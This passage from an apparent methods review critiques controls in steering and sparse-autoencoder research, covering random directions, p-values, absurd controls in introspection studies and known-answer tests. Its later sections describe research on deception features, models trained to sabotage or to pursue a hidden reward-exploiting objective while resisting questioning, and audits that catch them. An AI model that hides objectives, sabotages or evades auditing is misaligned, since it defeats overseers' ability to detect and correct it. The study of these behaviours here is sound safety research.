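$$h' = h - 2\,\|f_i(h)\,d_i\|\,r$$

The push therefore had the same size on every token, and $r$ stayed the same throughout the text. Lee and colleagues call this control "coherence-matched", meaning that all the pushes have the same direction, but they did not match the coherence of the output. To do that, a researcher would vary the strength of the random intervention until, for example, both sets of answers were equally predictable to an unsteered model.

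Suppression worked in 17 of the 36 cases by the usual standard, which is a drop of at least 0.3 in the average log-probability of the private tokens. According to the paper's full results, the random direction met the same standard in 13 of those 17 cases, and in 8 it had a larger effect than the chosen feature.

Lee and colleagues then added stricter criteria. The private tokens also had to move down the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the effect on both measures had to be at least five times that of the random direction. They call the ratio of the two effects selectivity, although Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is a difference. Only one case passed, and lowering the required ratio to two added two more. The ratio is unstable when the random direction's effect is close to zero. In the case that passed, it was about 2,000 for log-probability, mainly because the random direction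 had almost no effect.

For names, they also tried 20 random features from the same dictionary in four of the cases. The table shows the change in log-probability:

| | Chosen feature | Random directions (average of 3) | Random features (average of 20) | Random features with a stronger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 16 | -1.06 | -0.001 | -0.007 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen, layer 18 | -1.38 | -0.88 | -1.04 | 2 of 20 |
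| Llama, layer 8 | -4.57 | -1.97 | -6.60 | 14 of 20 |
| Gemma, layer 20 | -2.80 | -7.52 | -9.10 | 20 of 20 |

At layer 8 of Llama, random directions and random features lead to opposite conclusions when used as controls. The chosen feature had more than twice the effect of a random direction, but most random features had a larger effect than the chosen one. All these interventions had the same length, which shows that interventions of equal length can disrupt the model by different amounts.

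The case that passed, layer 16 of Llama, also did the least damage, changing accuracy on three sets of medical and general questions by at most one point. In the Qwen and Gemma cases, accuracy fell by 12 to 34 points, so much of the apparent privacy protection may have come from making the model worse overall.

This is strong evidence that a fall in log-probability cannot establish that a feature encodes private data. It is weaker evidence about what SAEs can do, because Lee and colleagues tested single features from fairly small dictionaries. In a follow-up experiment, they selected 150 features by how often they were active just before the private text. For 146 of the 150, ablation gave about the same result as a random intervention. This adds little, because they compared how much of the memorization effect was left after each intervention and counted the results as the same if the ratio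 was between 0.5 and 2. If ablating a feature removed 40% of the effect and the random intervention removed none, the ratio would be 0.6 and the feature would count as no better than random.

### How many random draws a study needs

A single random direction could be unusually weak or strong, so researchers need several. Suppose a researcher tests $m$ random directions and obtains effects $T_1, \dots, T_m$, while the real direction has effect $T$. A rank-based p-value counts how many random effects are at least as large:

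$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : T_k \ge T\}}{m + 1}$$

If the real direction is no different from the $m$ random ones, it is equally likely to take any of the $m+1$ places in the ranking, so it comes first by chance with probability $1/(m+1)$. This is the smallest p-value the test can give, so a researcher needs at least 19 random directions to reach 0.05, 99 to reach 0.01 and 999 to reach 0.001.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) used six random directions as controls. The study steered Llama 3.1 70B away from deception in 29 cases where the model had made something up without being told to deceive. A direction derived from instructed deception made 96.6% of the answers honest (28 of 29), and one derived from spontaneous deception made 86.2% honest (25 of 29). The random directions made 35% honest on average.

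The control is informative because more than a third of the fabrications disappeared without a deception direction. Some might have disappeared without any steering, just because the model answered again. With only six random directions, however, neither real direction could have a rank-based p-value below 1/7 (about 0.14), even if both beat all six. Luikham instead reports confidence intervals for the difference. These reflect the small number of cases, but testing more cases would not show how much the effect varies between random directions.

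*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* used many more draws but reports a p-value lower than those draws alone can support. A system prompt gave Qwen3-4B a secret word and told it to keep the word hidden. Suppressing the ten deception-related features that were most often active made the model reveal the word in every case where it had been hiding it. The paper compares this result with 100 random sets of ten features and reports p < 0.001, but the smallest possible rank-based value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. A later test compares one pair of features with 28 other pairs and also reports p < 0.001, but the minimum there is 1/29, or about 0.034. A lower p-value would require a further assumption, such as that the random results follow a bell curve, and the paper states none.

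How the study drew its random sets matters more than the exact p-value. It drew them from its own list of 112 deception-related features, so they do not show how ordinary features would perform. The intervention also multiplied each feature's existing activation, which leaves inactive features unchanged. The ten target features were active on 55% to 95% of the prompts and the others less often, so the intervention probably changed the control sets less. The list also includes one of the ten target features three times under different labels. If the study excluded target features by label, some control sets may have contained that feature.

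A study with few random draws can still be useful if it reports how much the results vary between them. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used only five random vectors, but its main effect stayed between 4.84 and 5.06 standardized units whichever one it subtracted. A feature's rank among random features doesn't show how large the difference is. In Lee and colleagues' results for layer 16 of Llama, the chosen feature beat all 20 random features, which gives a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048. Across 36 cases, one or two such results would be likely by luck (the false discovery problem). But the chosen feature's effect was about 75 standard deviations from the average random feature's, which luck does not plausibly explain.

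When computing time is limited, it may be better to test more random directions than to use more prompts. Testing 99 random directions on 10 prompts each takes about as many runs as testing 10 directions on 99 prompts, but lowers the smallest possible p-value from 0.09 to 0.01. The researcher should compare the random directions' effects with the real direction's effect on the same 10 prompts, because testing the real direction on more prompts would make its result less noisy than the others.

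### Specific effects and their meaning

A direction that outperforms 999 random ones has an effect that most directions lack. The comparison does not identify what the direction represents, because random directions are unlikely to represent anything close to the proposed concept. For example, a feature for exclamation marks could outperform every random direction in a study of flattery.

The one feature that passed Lee and colleagues' criteria made the patients' names less likely, did little harm to the model's other abilities and had far more effect than random features. It might store private data about these patients, or it might make the model less likely to write any name after the words "Patient Name". A random control can't distinguish between these explanations, because the feature would beat it in either case. To tell them apart, researchers would have to measure the feature's effect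 on names that were not in the training data.

Berg and colleagues' experiment has the same ambiguity. If random features left the rate of consciousness claims near 30%, that would rule out a general disturbance, but the "deception" features might still affect talk of pretending rather than the model's honesty. Other researchers have misinterpreted a steering effect even after finding that it was larger than the effect of a random control.

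## Absurd controls

A researcher who steers a model and asks only one question cannot tell an effect on the concept from a general bias towards answering "yes". A random control may miss this bias, because a direction can push towards "yes" harder than random directions do for reasons unrelated to its label. In an absurd control, the researcher steers the model with the same direction in the same way, but asks a question in the same format whose answer is plainly no.

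Suppose the target question is "Is this poem good?" An absurd control would be "Is this poem a bicycle?", because ignorance cannot explain a yes. "Is Australia larger than Asia?" also has a clear answer, but it isn't about the poem, so it may not reveal whether steering makes the model agree with anything said about the poem. Calling a 13-line poem a sonnet is false but plausible, so a model that says yes to "Is this poem a sonnet?" may have miscounted the lines.

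### Concept injection

Most of the evidence on absurd controls comes from studies of introspection, which test whether a model can notice changes to its own activations. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used a form of steering called concept injection. Lindsey got a direction for a word such as "oceans" by recording the activations of Anthropic's Claude models just before they answered "Tell me about oceans" and subtracting their average activations for 100 other words.

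Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so in half of the trials. Lindsey asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. In injection trials, Lindsey added the direction from just before this question until the end of the answer. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named the right concept about 20% of the time. Without injection, the production models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials.

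Injection might bias the model towards "yes" or make it less confident in all its answers, so as a control, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no. Half were factual ("Do penguins live at the North Pole?") and half were about the model ("Are you able to make phone calls?"). Injection did not increase the rate of yes answers.

### Plain questions and a cow

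*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, repeats the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. At layer 30, its best layer, Qwen reported an injected thought in 53.9% of coherent answers. It reported none in 30 trials without injection, so the true rate could still be as high as about 10%.

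They asked both models Lindsey's 20 questions while injecting ten concepts at 15 layers and five strengths, for 750 trials per question. Qwen normally answered no to 18 of the questions. With injection, it answered yes to 17 of these in fewer than 3% of trials each. The exception was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", at 22.7%. In the main experiment, "apple" made up about three quarters of Qwen's wrong answers about the injected concept, so injection may have made fruit a likely topic whatever the concept was. Llama's one exception was "Do snakes have eyelids?", at 11.2%.

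Lederman and Mahowald also wrote questions that copied the format of the experiment. In one prompt, the researcher asks how well the model can detect whether Donald Trump is injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, and says that Trump will do so in half of the trials. Without steering, Qwen always said that Trump was not injecting thoughts. With steering at layer 30 and strength 6, 16.3% of its coherent answers said that he was. In another prompt, the researcher claims to be able to give the model the sensation of having hands. At the same layer and strength, Qwen said it could feel them 29% of the time.

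Averaging may explain part of the gap between the plain questions and these. The low rates on the plain questions are averages over 75 combinations of layer and strength, while the 16.3% and 29% come from a single combination. A plain question with a rate of 0.4% got three yeses in 750 trials, and all three could have come from the ten trials at one combination. Even so, a researcher who asked only the plain questions would have concluded that Qwen had almost no yes-bias, which was wrong for the format that mattered.

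### Why the authors still credit detection

Lederman and Mahowald nevertheless conclude that Qwen can detect injections at some layers, because at those layers it accepted none of the false claims as often as it reported injected thoughts. Qwen also agreed more readily to a claim about something a researcher can really do than to a claim about an impossible bodily experience. They consider this consistent with some genuine access to its internal states.

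The researchers used a third-person control to choose the layers. The steered model read a transcript of the experiment on another model and judged whether that model had received an injection. The transcript contains no evidence either way. At many layers, the steered model answered yes about the other model roughly as often as about itself, and the researchers attribute those answers to bias. Between layers 20 and 35, at the higher strengths, it answered yes less often about the other model than about itself, so they concentrated on those settings.

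An earlier version of the paper took the gap between the two conditions as evidence that the model has direct access to its own states. However, the third-person prompt was also much longer. With long prompts about the model itself that included the transcript, the rate of reports at early layers fell to about the third-person level. A short prompt about another model, called Chat, produced far more yes answers than the long third-person prompt, though often still significantly fewer than the original question. The researchers say these results made them less confident that the model has direct access to its states.

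The same confound weakens their choice of layers. A layer could show few yes answers to the third-person question because steering has less effect after a long prompt, and the gap would then be weak evidence of detection. The questions about hands and the cow do not have this flaw, because their prompts are about as short as the original.

### What answer rates can hide

The argument that detection beat the absurd controls compares rates of yes answers. As with the zeros in Berg and colleagues' control conditions, a rate depends on where the model starts as well as on how far steering moves it:

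| Logit difference without steering | "Yes" without steering | "Yes" after a shift of +2 | "Yes" after a shift of +5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| -12 | 0.0006% | 0.005% | 0.09% |
| -8 | 0.03% | 0.25% | 4.7% |
| -4 | 1.8% | 12% | 73% |
| -1 | 27% | 73% | 98% |

Raising the log-odds of a yes by 2 turns a likely no into a likely yes when the model starts at -1. When it starts at -12, the same shift produces about one yes in 22,000 answers. Even a shift of 5 from -12 would produce, on average, fewer than one yes in the 750 trials that Lederman and Mahowald ran for each plain question.

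Their sampling settings make small probabilities even harder to see. They used a top-p of 0.8, which means the program samples only from the most likely next tokens, added in order until their probabilities total at least 80%. If the model gives "no" a probability of 85% as the first word of its answer, the program never samples "yes".

Differences in starting point could also explain their ranking of the questions. Suppose steering adds exactly 8 to the logit difference on every question, and that the questions about injected thoughts, hands and the cow start at -7.8, -8.9 and -9.6. Without steering, the model would say yes to each less than 0.05% of the time. With steering, the rates would be about 55%, 29% and 17%, close to what they found. These starting points are invented, but they show that the target question can have a higher rate without steering having a larger effect on its logit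 difference.

How much a given shift in log-odds changes the rate of affirmative answers depends on the starting rate. When Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the rate from 20% to 42%, a shift of about 1.1 in log-odds, though only 2 of the 50 answers suggested awareness of the injection. If the question had started at log-odds of -8, as some of the 20 control questions perhaps did, the same shift would have raised the rate from 0.03% to 0.1%, a change too small to notice.

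Lederman and Mahowald have some evidence that does not depend on rates. They used the logit lens to read the ratio of "yes" to "no" at intermediate layers. On trials where the model denied an injection, steering had strongly raised this ratio in the middle layers. On the plain questions, steering mostly left it at or below its normal level. This counts against the idea that steering pushes the model towards "yes" on every question. However, they did not report the same measurement for the questions about the cow or the hands, where they had found the bias.

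### Fourteen open models

Godet (2025), in the forum post *Introspection or confusion?*, had already compared logit differences in small open models, using "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as the control. In Mistral's 22-billion-parameter model, stronger steering raised the logit difference similarly on the control and on the question about an injected thought. At one intermediate strength, the model answered yes to the injected-thought question and no to the control, so it would have passed a test based only on its answers. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared the two kinds of question in Llama 3.1 8B at 40 combinations of layer and strength. It concluded that stronger injection increased the model's bias toward yes but not its sensitivity, and then used tests in which that bias cannot help.

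Sridharan (2026), in the forum post *Introspection or entropy?*, extended the comparison to 14 open models from five families, with 50 concepts, seven layers per model and five strengths. The model had to answer only YES or NO, and the controls were questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" With $x$ as the logit difference, Sridharan computed for each model

$$\text{score} = \left(x_{\text{target}}^{\text{steered}} - x_{\text{target}}^{\text{unsteered}}\right) - \left(x_{\text{control}}^{\text{steered}} - x_{\text{control}}^{\text{unsteered}}\right)$$

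The score is an interaction contrast, the change steering causes on the target question minus the change it causes on the control question. It should be clearly positive if the model detects injections, and zero if steering has the same effect on both questions.

The average score was 0.013, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.138 to 0.163, but some models scored far from that average. Qwen-1.7B scored 4.14 and Llama-3B scored 3.27, while OLMo-7B scored -2.79 and Qwen-32B scored -2.83. With a spread that large, an interval based on the variation between the 14 models would extend at least about 1 in each direction. The reported interval is presumably narrower because many results from the same model were counted as separate observations. The near-zero average is therefore poor evidence that a typical model has no detection effect.

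Sridharan's explanation, which Godet had also suggested, is that steering pushes confident answers towards uncertainty. Questions with a strongly negative logit difference moved up a lot, while those that started near zero moved little. This loss of confidence alone can produce a nonzero score. Suppose steering shrinks every logit difference by 40%. A target question that starts at -2 moves up by 0.8 and a control that starts at -9 moves up by 3.6, so the score is -2.8, even though steering has the same proportional effect on both. Controls therefore still need to start from a similar level of confidence to the target questions, even when the score uses logits.

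To separate loss of confidence from yes-bias, Sridharan reversed the questions. The explanations make different predictions:

| | "Did you detect an injected thought?" | "Was this a control trial?" | "Is the Earth flat?" | "Is the Earth round?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-bias | towards yes | towards yes | towards yes | towards yes |
| Loss of confidence | towards yes | towards no, if it starts at yes | towards yes | towards no |
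| Detection | towards yes | towards no | no change | no change |

The results differed between models. In Qwen-8B and Gemma-27B, injection moved the reversed factual questions strongly towards "no", which fits loss of confidence. In Gemma-1B it moved both reversed questions towards "yes", which fits yes-bias. Qwen-14B moved towards "no" on the factual questions but strongly towards "yes" when asked whether this was a control trial, as if injection had made it more certain that nothing had happened. When Sridharan plotted all the questions by their starting logit difference, most of the irregularity disappeared, and large differences in either direction shrank towards zero. Loss of confidence therefore describes the average effect well, but it does not predict well how a particular model will answer a particular question.

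The table in Lederman and Mahowald's paper happens to include a version of the reversed test. Without steering, Qwen wrongly said yes to two of the 20 questions: whether household fires can destroy diamonds and whether it remembers earlier conversations. With steering, it said yes to them 51.5% and 54.0% of the time. A bias towards yes should have kept these rates high, whereas a loss of confidence would lower them towards 50%. However, Lederman and Mahowald asked each question only once without steering, and garbled answers could also have lowered the rates.

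### Where the studies conflict

On plain questions, the two studies seem to contradict each other. Sridharan found that injection often shifts the answer to "Is the Earth flat?" towards "yes" as much as it shifts the answer to the question about injected thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald found hardly any extra "yes" answers and, with the logit lens, mostly no shift towards "yes". The scarcity of extra "yes" answers is consistent with Sridharan's results, because a large shift can still leave the answer at "no". The logit lens results are harder to reconcile. Sridharan measured the final output when the model had to give a one-word answer, while Lederman and Mahowald looked at intermediate layers, so the studies may have measured different things.

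The two studies also covered different settings. Sridharan's score averages over all layers and strengths, including some where Lederman and Mahowald also attribute the yes answers to bias, so a real effect at a few layers could disappear in the average. Neither study measured logit differences on an absurd question in the experiment's own format, which would have combined the better parts of both designs.

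Sridharan's other main result comes from a mismatch test, which injected one concept, such as masquerades, while asking whether the model detected a thought about another, such as oceans. The models moved towards "yes" about as much as when the concepts matched, with no significant difference in any model. Sridharan takes this as evidence against introspection. Lederman and Mahowald, however, argue that models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. A model like that would also fail the mismatch test, so the result is less of a conflict than it appears. The test rules out a report that depends on the concept, but it cannot distinguish a vague sense of disturbance from a bias towards "yes".

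### Steering that stops before the question

A commenter on Sridharan's post pointed out that steering stayed on while the models answered, so it disturbed the answers directly. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) avoided this by steering Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only during the first part of a conversation, then switching steering off before asking whether an injection had taken place. When the context included a document explaining how a model could notice an injection, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%.

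They used control questions from four levels of confidence. Questions with an obvious no or an obvious yes moved by less than 0.2 percentage points, and they take this as confirmation that there is no general yes-bias. This result isn't enough by itself, because the same shift in logit difference can barely change the probability of an obvious answer. Raising "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9% takes a shift of about 4.4, and the same shift from a logit difference of -12 would raise "yes" only to 0.05%.

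The ambiguous questions are much better evidence. The model was about evenly split on questions such as "Does pineapple belong on pizza?", and a shift of 4.4 would have raised "yes" from 50% to 99%. The largest change was 8 points, so injection did not add a constant shift towards "yes". It could still have reduced the model's confidence, since that would move answers towards 50% and would not show in answers that started there. The most troubling controls were four questions that models often get wrong, including the one about snakes' eyelids. Answers to these moved by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts they moved more than the answer to the question about injection.

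Loss of confidence alone does not explain all the results. When the model was asked more vaguely whether some concept seemed salient, the average of its correct-yes and correct-no rates reached 84% under one prompt. To reach that average, the model must say yes at least 68% of the time after injection, but a model that was merely losing confidence would say yes at most 50% of the time. The model could also often pick the injected concept from a list of nine with steering switched off. Lederman and Mahowald reply that traces of the steering may remain in the stored activations and make the concept more likely even if the model hasn't recognized anything.

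### Choosing the control questions

The control should have the same format as the target, including the prompt length, the allowed answers, and the tokens on which steering applies. The third-person control differed from the target in length, and this looked like a difference in self-knowledge.

Matching the starting confidence is just as important and harder to do. The researcher can measure the unsteered logit difference on many candidate questions and keep those close to the target. But a question the model answers with yes 30% of the time without steering is not one it treats as absurd. Most absurd questions start far below the target, so a zero on them may be a floor effect, where the measure cannot register the change.

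One way around this is to use questions with a range of starting points and estimate how steering moves an ordinary question. For control questions with unsteered logit difference $x_q$, the researcher can fit

$$\Delta x_q = a + b\,x_q$$

Here $\Delta x_q$ is the change under steering. A positive $a$ indicates yes-bias, and a negative $b$ indicates loss of confidence. If $a = 1$ and $b = -0.3$, a target question that starts at -4 should rise by 2.2 even if steering has no special effect on it. A rise of 2.5 would then be unremarkable, but a rise of 6 would need another explanation. The straight line is an approximation, and the prediction means little unless the range of the controls' starting points includes the target's.

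Controls should also vary in how absurd they are. Lederman and Mahowald learned more by asking about hands and about a cow than they would have from either question alone, because the rates suggest that the bias is stronger for claims about the model itself. An experiment on injected thoughts might ask whether the model has a body, then whether it is in a particular city, and then the cow question. Asking several questions at each level protects against quirks such as Qwen's tendency to favor fruit.

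Finally, the researcher should also ask the target and control questions in reversed form. A yes-bias raises agreement with both a claim and its opposite, but a real change of answer should not. Reversing a question can cause its own problems, as "Was this a control trial?" seems to have done, so the researcher should check that the unsteered model answers both versions consistently.

### What a yes to an absurd question means

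Even with matched controls, a model may answer yes to an absurd question for reasons other than a yes-bias. The cow prompt states that Trump will inject thoughts in half of the trials. A model that accepts this premise has reason to answer yes half the time, and the unsteered model's constant no shows that it rejects the premise. Steering may make the model more likely to go along with a silly story, in which case the control measures a tendency towards fiction. That would still be a problem for a study of roleplay features, but for a different reason. An absurd question without a story, such as whether the model is a teapot, would help to distinguish this tendency from a yes-bias.

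The question about hands has the opposite weakness. The researcher has told the model to expect a change to its internal state, and steering does change that state. If the model notices something unusual, it may attribute it to the only cause it was given and report hands. Some of the 29% could then be cases where the model detected a real change but misinterpreted it, and subtracting the 29% from the target rate would remove part of the effect under study. The cow question is less prone to this problem because an unusual internal state isn't evidence about a cow.

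Passing an absurd control also doesn't show what the model is responding to. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition that tampered with the prompt text instead of the activations. Three open models could not reliably tell the two kinds of tampering apart. Their "yes" answers may have been responses to anything irregular, including strange input, and a control question about a cow would not have revealed this.

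### Questions for the deception features

An absurd control for Berg and colleagues' experiment would keep the self-referential prompt and the steering but change the question. Replacing "subjectively conscious" in their wording gives "Are you made of granite in this moment?" and the more plausible "Are you hungry in this moment?"

The researcher should compare logit differences, because a shift of roughly 4 raised the rate of consciousness claims to 96% but would hardly ever produce a yes to a question about granite that starts at -12. A control that starts at -3 would be far more informative, because the same shift would raise its rate of yes answers from 5% to 73%.

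Loss of confidence is not a sufficient explanation, because it could not take the model past 50%. Yes-bias remains possible, even though amplification has the opposite effect. If the feature directions lower "yes" relative to "no", amplifying them will produce more noes and suppressing them more yeses, whatever the question. Asking "Are you free of subjective experience in this moment?" would help, because under a pure yes-bias, suppression should produce more yeses to that question too. If it produced fewer while claims of consciousness rose, and answers to the granite and hunger questions moved no more than their starting points predict, yes-bias would no longer be a good explanation. The change would then be specific to what the model says about its experience, although it could still be a change in the role it is playing.

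## Controls with a known answer

A method that never detects anything passes every absurd control, just as a failed PCR test passes its negative control. Researchers can test for this problem with a ground-truth control, a case whose correct answer they know without relying on the method under test. If they include both cases where the answer is yes and cases where it is no, they can measure the method's hit rate (the share of yes cases it detects) and its false alarm rate (the share of no cases it wrongly flags).

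Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used this kind of control in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* to check Anthropic's procedure for auditing new models. They trained three models to sabotage the company, and a human auditor working with an automated agent identified all three without flagging two benign models. With so few cases, the true hit rate could be as low as 29% and the false alarm rate as high as 84% (95% confidence limits). They also did not train the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the test covers only the easier case.

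### Questions with established answers

Factual questions are the simplest source of known answers. Berg and colleagues used TruthfulQA for this purpose, and their model was truthful 44% of the time with the deception features suppressed and 20% with them amplified. They treat the difference as evidence about honesty, but accuracy also depends on what the model knows:

$$a = k\,h + (1-k)\,g$$

Here $a$ is accuracy, $k$ is the share of questions for which the model represents the correct answer, $h$ is how often it then gives that answer, and $g$ is how often it is right on the remaining questions. Honesty mainly affects $h$. Suppose $g$ is zero. If $k$ is 0.5 in both conditions, accuracies of 20% and 44% mean that $h$ is 0.4 under amplification and 0.88 under suppression, a large difference in honesty. But the same accuracies fit a model that always says what it represents as true ($h = 1$),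 with $k$ at 0.20 under amplification and 0.44 under suppression. Steering is unlikely to teach a model new facts, but amplification could easily interfere with recall.

TruthfulQA makes the two explanations especially hard to separate. A model that has learned one of the benchmark's misconceptions from human writing would be honest in repeating it. The original scoring rule also counts "I don't know" as truthful, so steering that makes a model evasive can raise the score without making the model more honest or better informed.

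*Disentangling Deception and Hallucination Failures in LLMs* (2026) argues that deception and hallucination can produce similar outputs through different mechanisms. To study this, it uses factual questions about named entities and changes how the model expresses its knowledge without changing the knowledge itself.

A steering study could use a similar control. The researcher would ask each question many times without steering, keep the questions that the model always answers correctly, and then instruct it to lie. If suppressing the features brings back the correct answers, the features affect the model's output and not just its knowledge. Greater honesty should not improve accuracy on questions that the model always gets wrong without steering, so an equal gain there would count against the honesty explanation. The researcher would also need to test suppression with a harmless instruction,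 such as answering in capital letters, because the features might affect obedience instead of honesty.

Known answers can also make a null result more informative. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* ablated 300 SAE features one at a time and found that calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, changed by an average of 0.0125 percentage points. Steering with the 50 to 300 features that had looked most useful under ablation did not improve accuracy or calibration, and often made both worse. CORAL's own steering method, which does not use individual features, improved calibration by more than 15 points, so the null result cannot be explained by a measure too insensitive to detect a large improvement. A poor choice of features could still explain it, because the study preselected features by how active they were and how well they correlated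 with correct answers, and neither is a reliable guide to causal effects.

When a researcher uses known answers to select features, the test questions have to be new. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, uses separate questions to find features and to test them. To keep the controls from being too weak, it draws random controls only from features that are active on the test questions, and tests each feature on up to ten questions where it is most active.

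### Inputs with known labels

In some experiments, the researcher knows a property of the input, such as whether it mentions an entity the model can recall facts about. Ferrando and colleagues found features that distinguish these known entities from unknown ones. In the 2026 workshop paper *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino looked for the same pattern in Qwen3.6-27B, then tested whether the features could improve the model's decisions about when to answer and when to refuse.

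The best single feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814. An ordinary probe reached 0.887, but the difference was not statistically significant. Steering with that feature alone had no effect on how appropriately the model refused. Vicentino then ablated 200 features at once, about 0.3% of the dictionary, and the effect differed from that of random sets of the same size by 4 to 8 standard deviations.

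A study that stopped at the random control would have reported a success. Vicentino went on to have a Claude model judge whether the answers about known entities were correct:

| Answers about known entities | Incorrect | Correct | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 62% | 8% | 30% |
| After ablation | 77% | 0% | 23% |

The last column covers the answers that fall in neither of the other two. If those answers were refusals, the model had replaced both refusals and correct answers about entities it knew with invented ones. A researcher who counted only refusals would have seen the model refuse less often about these entities, which is what better calibration should look like.

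The percentages would fit a sample as small as 13 questions, in which case the fall from 8% to 0% is a change in one answer. The model also got only 8% of questions right before any intervention, so it may not know much about the "known" entities, and the labels may reflect how famous the entities are more than what the model knows.

Vicentino concludes that the intervention identifies a circuit that induces hallucination. A simpler explanation is that the 200 features carry information the model needs to recall facts, and that the model guesses when they are removed. The result also doesn't show that steering is ineffective in general. Yang, Qiu and colleagues, in *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, cite earlier work in which steering reduced hallucinations.

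*AudioSAE* (2026) reports a more favourable result for features, using recordings known either to contain speech or to contain none. It studied Whisper, a speech recognition model that sometimes transcribes speech when there is none. Steering 100 SAE features cut the rate of these errors from 0.37 to 0.11, averaged over three collections of non-speech sound. A model that never transcribed anything would make none of these errors, so the study also tested recordings of real speech, where the word error rate rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. The features apparently came from one of the three sound collections, which may have somewhat improved the result on that collection.

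### Dictionaries built from known variables

A label on the input does not show how the model represents it. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) built a dictionary whose features have known meanings and used it as a standard for evaluating SAEs.

They chose a task that researchers had already studied closely in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The correct next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once. On average, the model's logit for the correct name is about 3.3 higher than its logit for the repeated one, which makes the correct name about 27 times as likely.

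Three variables describe every such sentence: the name that appears once (call it $x$), the repeated name ($y$), and which of them comes first ($z$). Makelov and colleagues approximated the activation as an average plus one vector for each variable:

$$\hat h = \mathbb{E}[h] + u_x + u_y + u_z, \qquad u_x = \mathbb{E}[h \mid x] - \mathbb{E}[h]$$

To get the vector for $x = \text{Mary}$, for instance, they averaged the activations over all sentences in which Mary is the correct answer and subtracted the overall average. The vectors for the other two variables come from the same calculation. A researcher can then change the answer from Mary to Alex by editing one part of the activation:

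$$h' = h - u_{\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{Alex}}$$

The correct outcome of this edit is also known. The researcher runs the model on the same sentence with Alex in Mary's place and copies the resulting activation into the original run. Makelov and colleagues counted an edit as accurate if it led to the same next word as copying the activation did.

For SAEs, Makelov and colleagues let a search choose which feature to remove and which to add for each edit. A dictionary could cheat at this test by having one feature for every combination of names and word order, because swapping that feature would replace the whole activation. They therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed, using a weight for each feature:

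$$\text{weight}_i = \frac{f_i(h)\,d_i \cdot (\hat h - b^{\mathrm{dec}})}{\|\hat h - b^{\mathrm{dec}}\|^2}$$

The weights of all the active features add up to 1, so a good edit is accurate while removing little weight.

Standard SAEs trained on sentences from the task reconstructed the activations well enough for the model to do the task, but were much worse for editing than the supervised dictionary. Two newer types, gated SAEs and especially TopK SAEs, were competitive with the dictionary. TopK SAEs also came closest to the true features in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test. Both types did best when the search could use any active feature, and somewhat less well when it had to pick features by how well their activity matched the variables. SAEs with random, frozen directions did much worse, so the editing test can distinguish learned features from random ones.

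The good results are for SAEs trained on this one kind of sentence, whereas most researchers use dictionaries trained on general text. Standard SAEs trained on general text did worse. In a 2024 version of the paper, Makelov and colleagues often had to change 32 or more of these SAEs' features to get a significant effect, and found the SAEs no better for editing than task SAEs with frozen random directions. These results don't show how a TopK dictionary trained on general text would compare.

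The 2024 version concluded that both kinds of SAE fall short of supervised features. A follow-up, *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, explains that the first evaluation was exploratory and did not try to get the best performance out of SAEs. The first verdict was too negative even though the right answer was known, because the result also depended on how well the researchers had tuned the method.

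A supervised dictionary can also show what an SAE has missed. In one part of GPT-2, the activations represent both names, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. The task SAEs reliably learned features for the correct name but few for the repeated one, whose vectors were slightly shorter. When Makelov and colleagues shrank the vectors for the correct name, the SAEs began to learn features for the repeated name. A researcher who had only the SAE might have concluded that this part of the model does not use the repeated name.

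The standard is limited because the researchers choose the variables, and an SAE could divide the same information in another useful way. Searching over features reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the target of every edit still depends on the chosen variables. Finding good variables also takes considerable work, even for a rigidly structured sentence, and nobody has a comparable list for flattery or deception.

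### Models with a planted behaviour

For such open-ended behaviour, researchers can create the known answer by training it into a model. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the reward model that scores answers during RLHF, and trained it not to reveal it. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, the successful teams relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed.

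Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate in them. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited the biases, and finally to resist questioning about them. They left five biases out of the second stage, but the model came to exploit those more too, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just individual habits.

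They also searched a dictionary trained on the original Llama. Among the 20 most active features, one was active wherever the model exploited a bias, whether by adding a film recommendation or writing an unnecessary decimal. In the original model, it was mainly active on technical text, including chemistry, so a label based on that text would have poorly described what the feature tracked after training. They did not run an auditing game, so they do not know whether finding this feature would have helped a team discover the objective.

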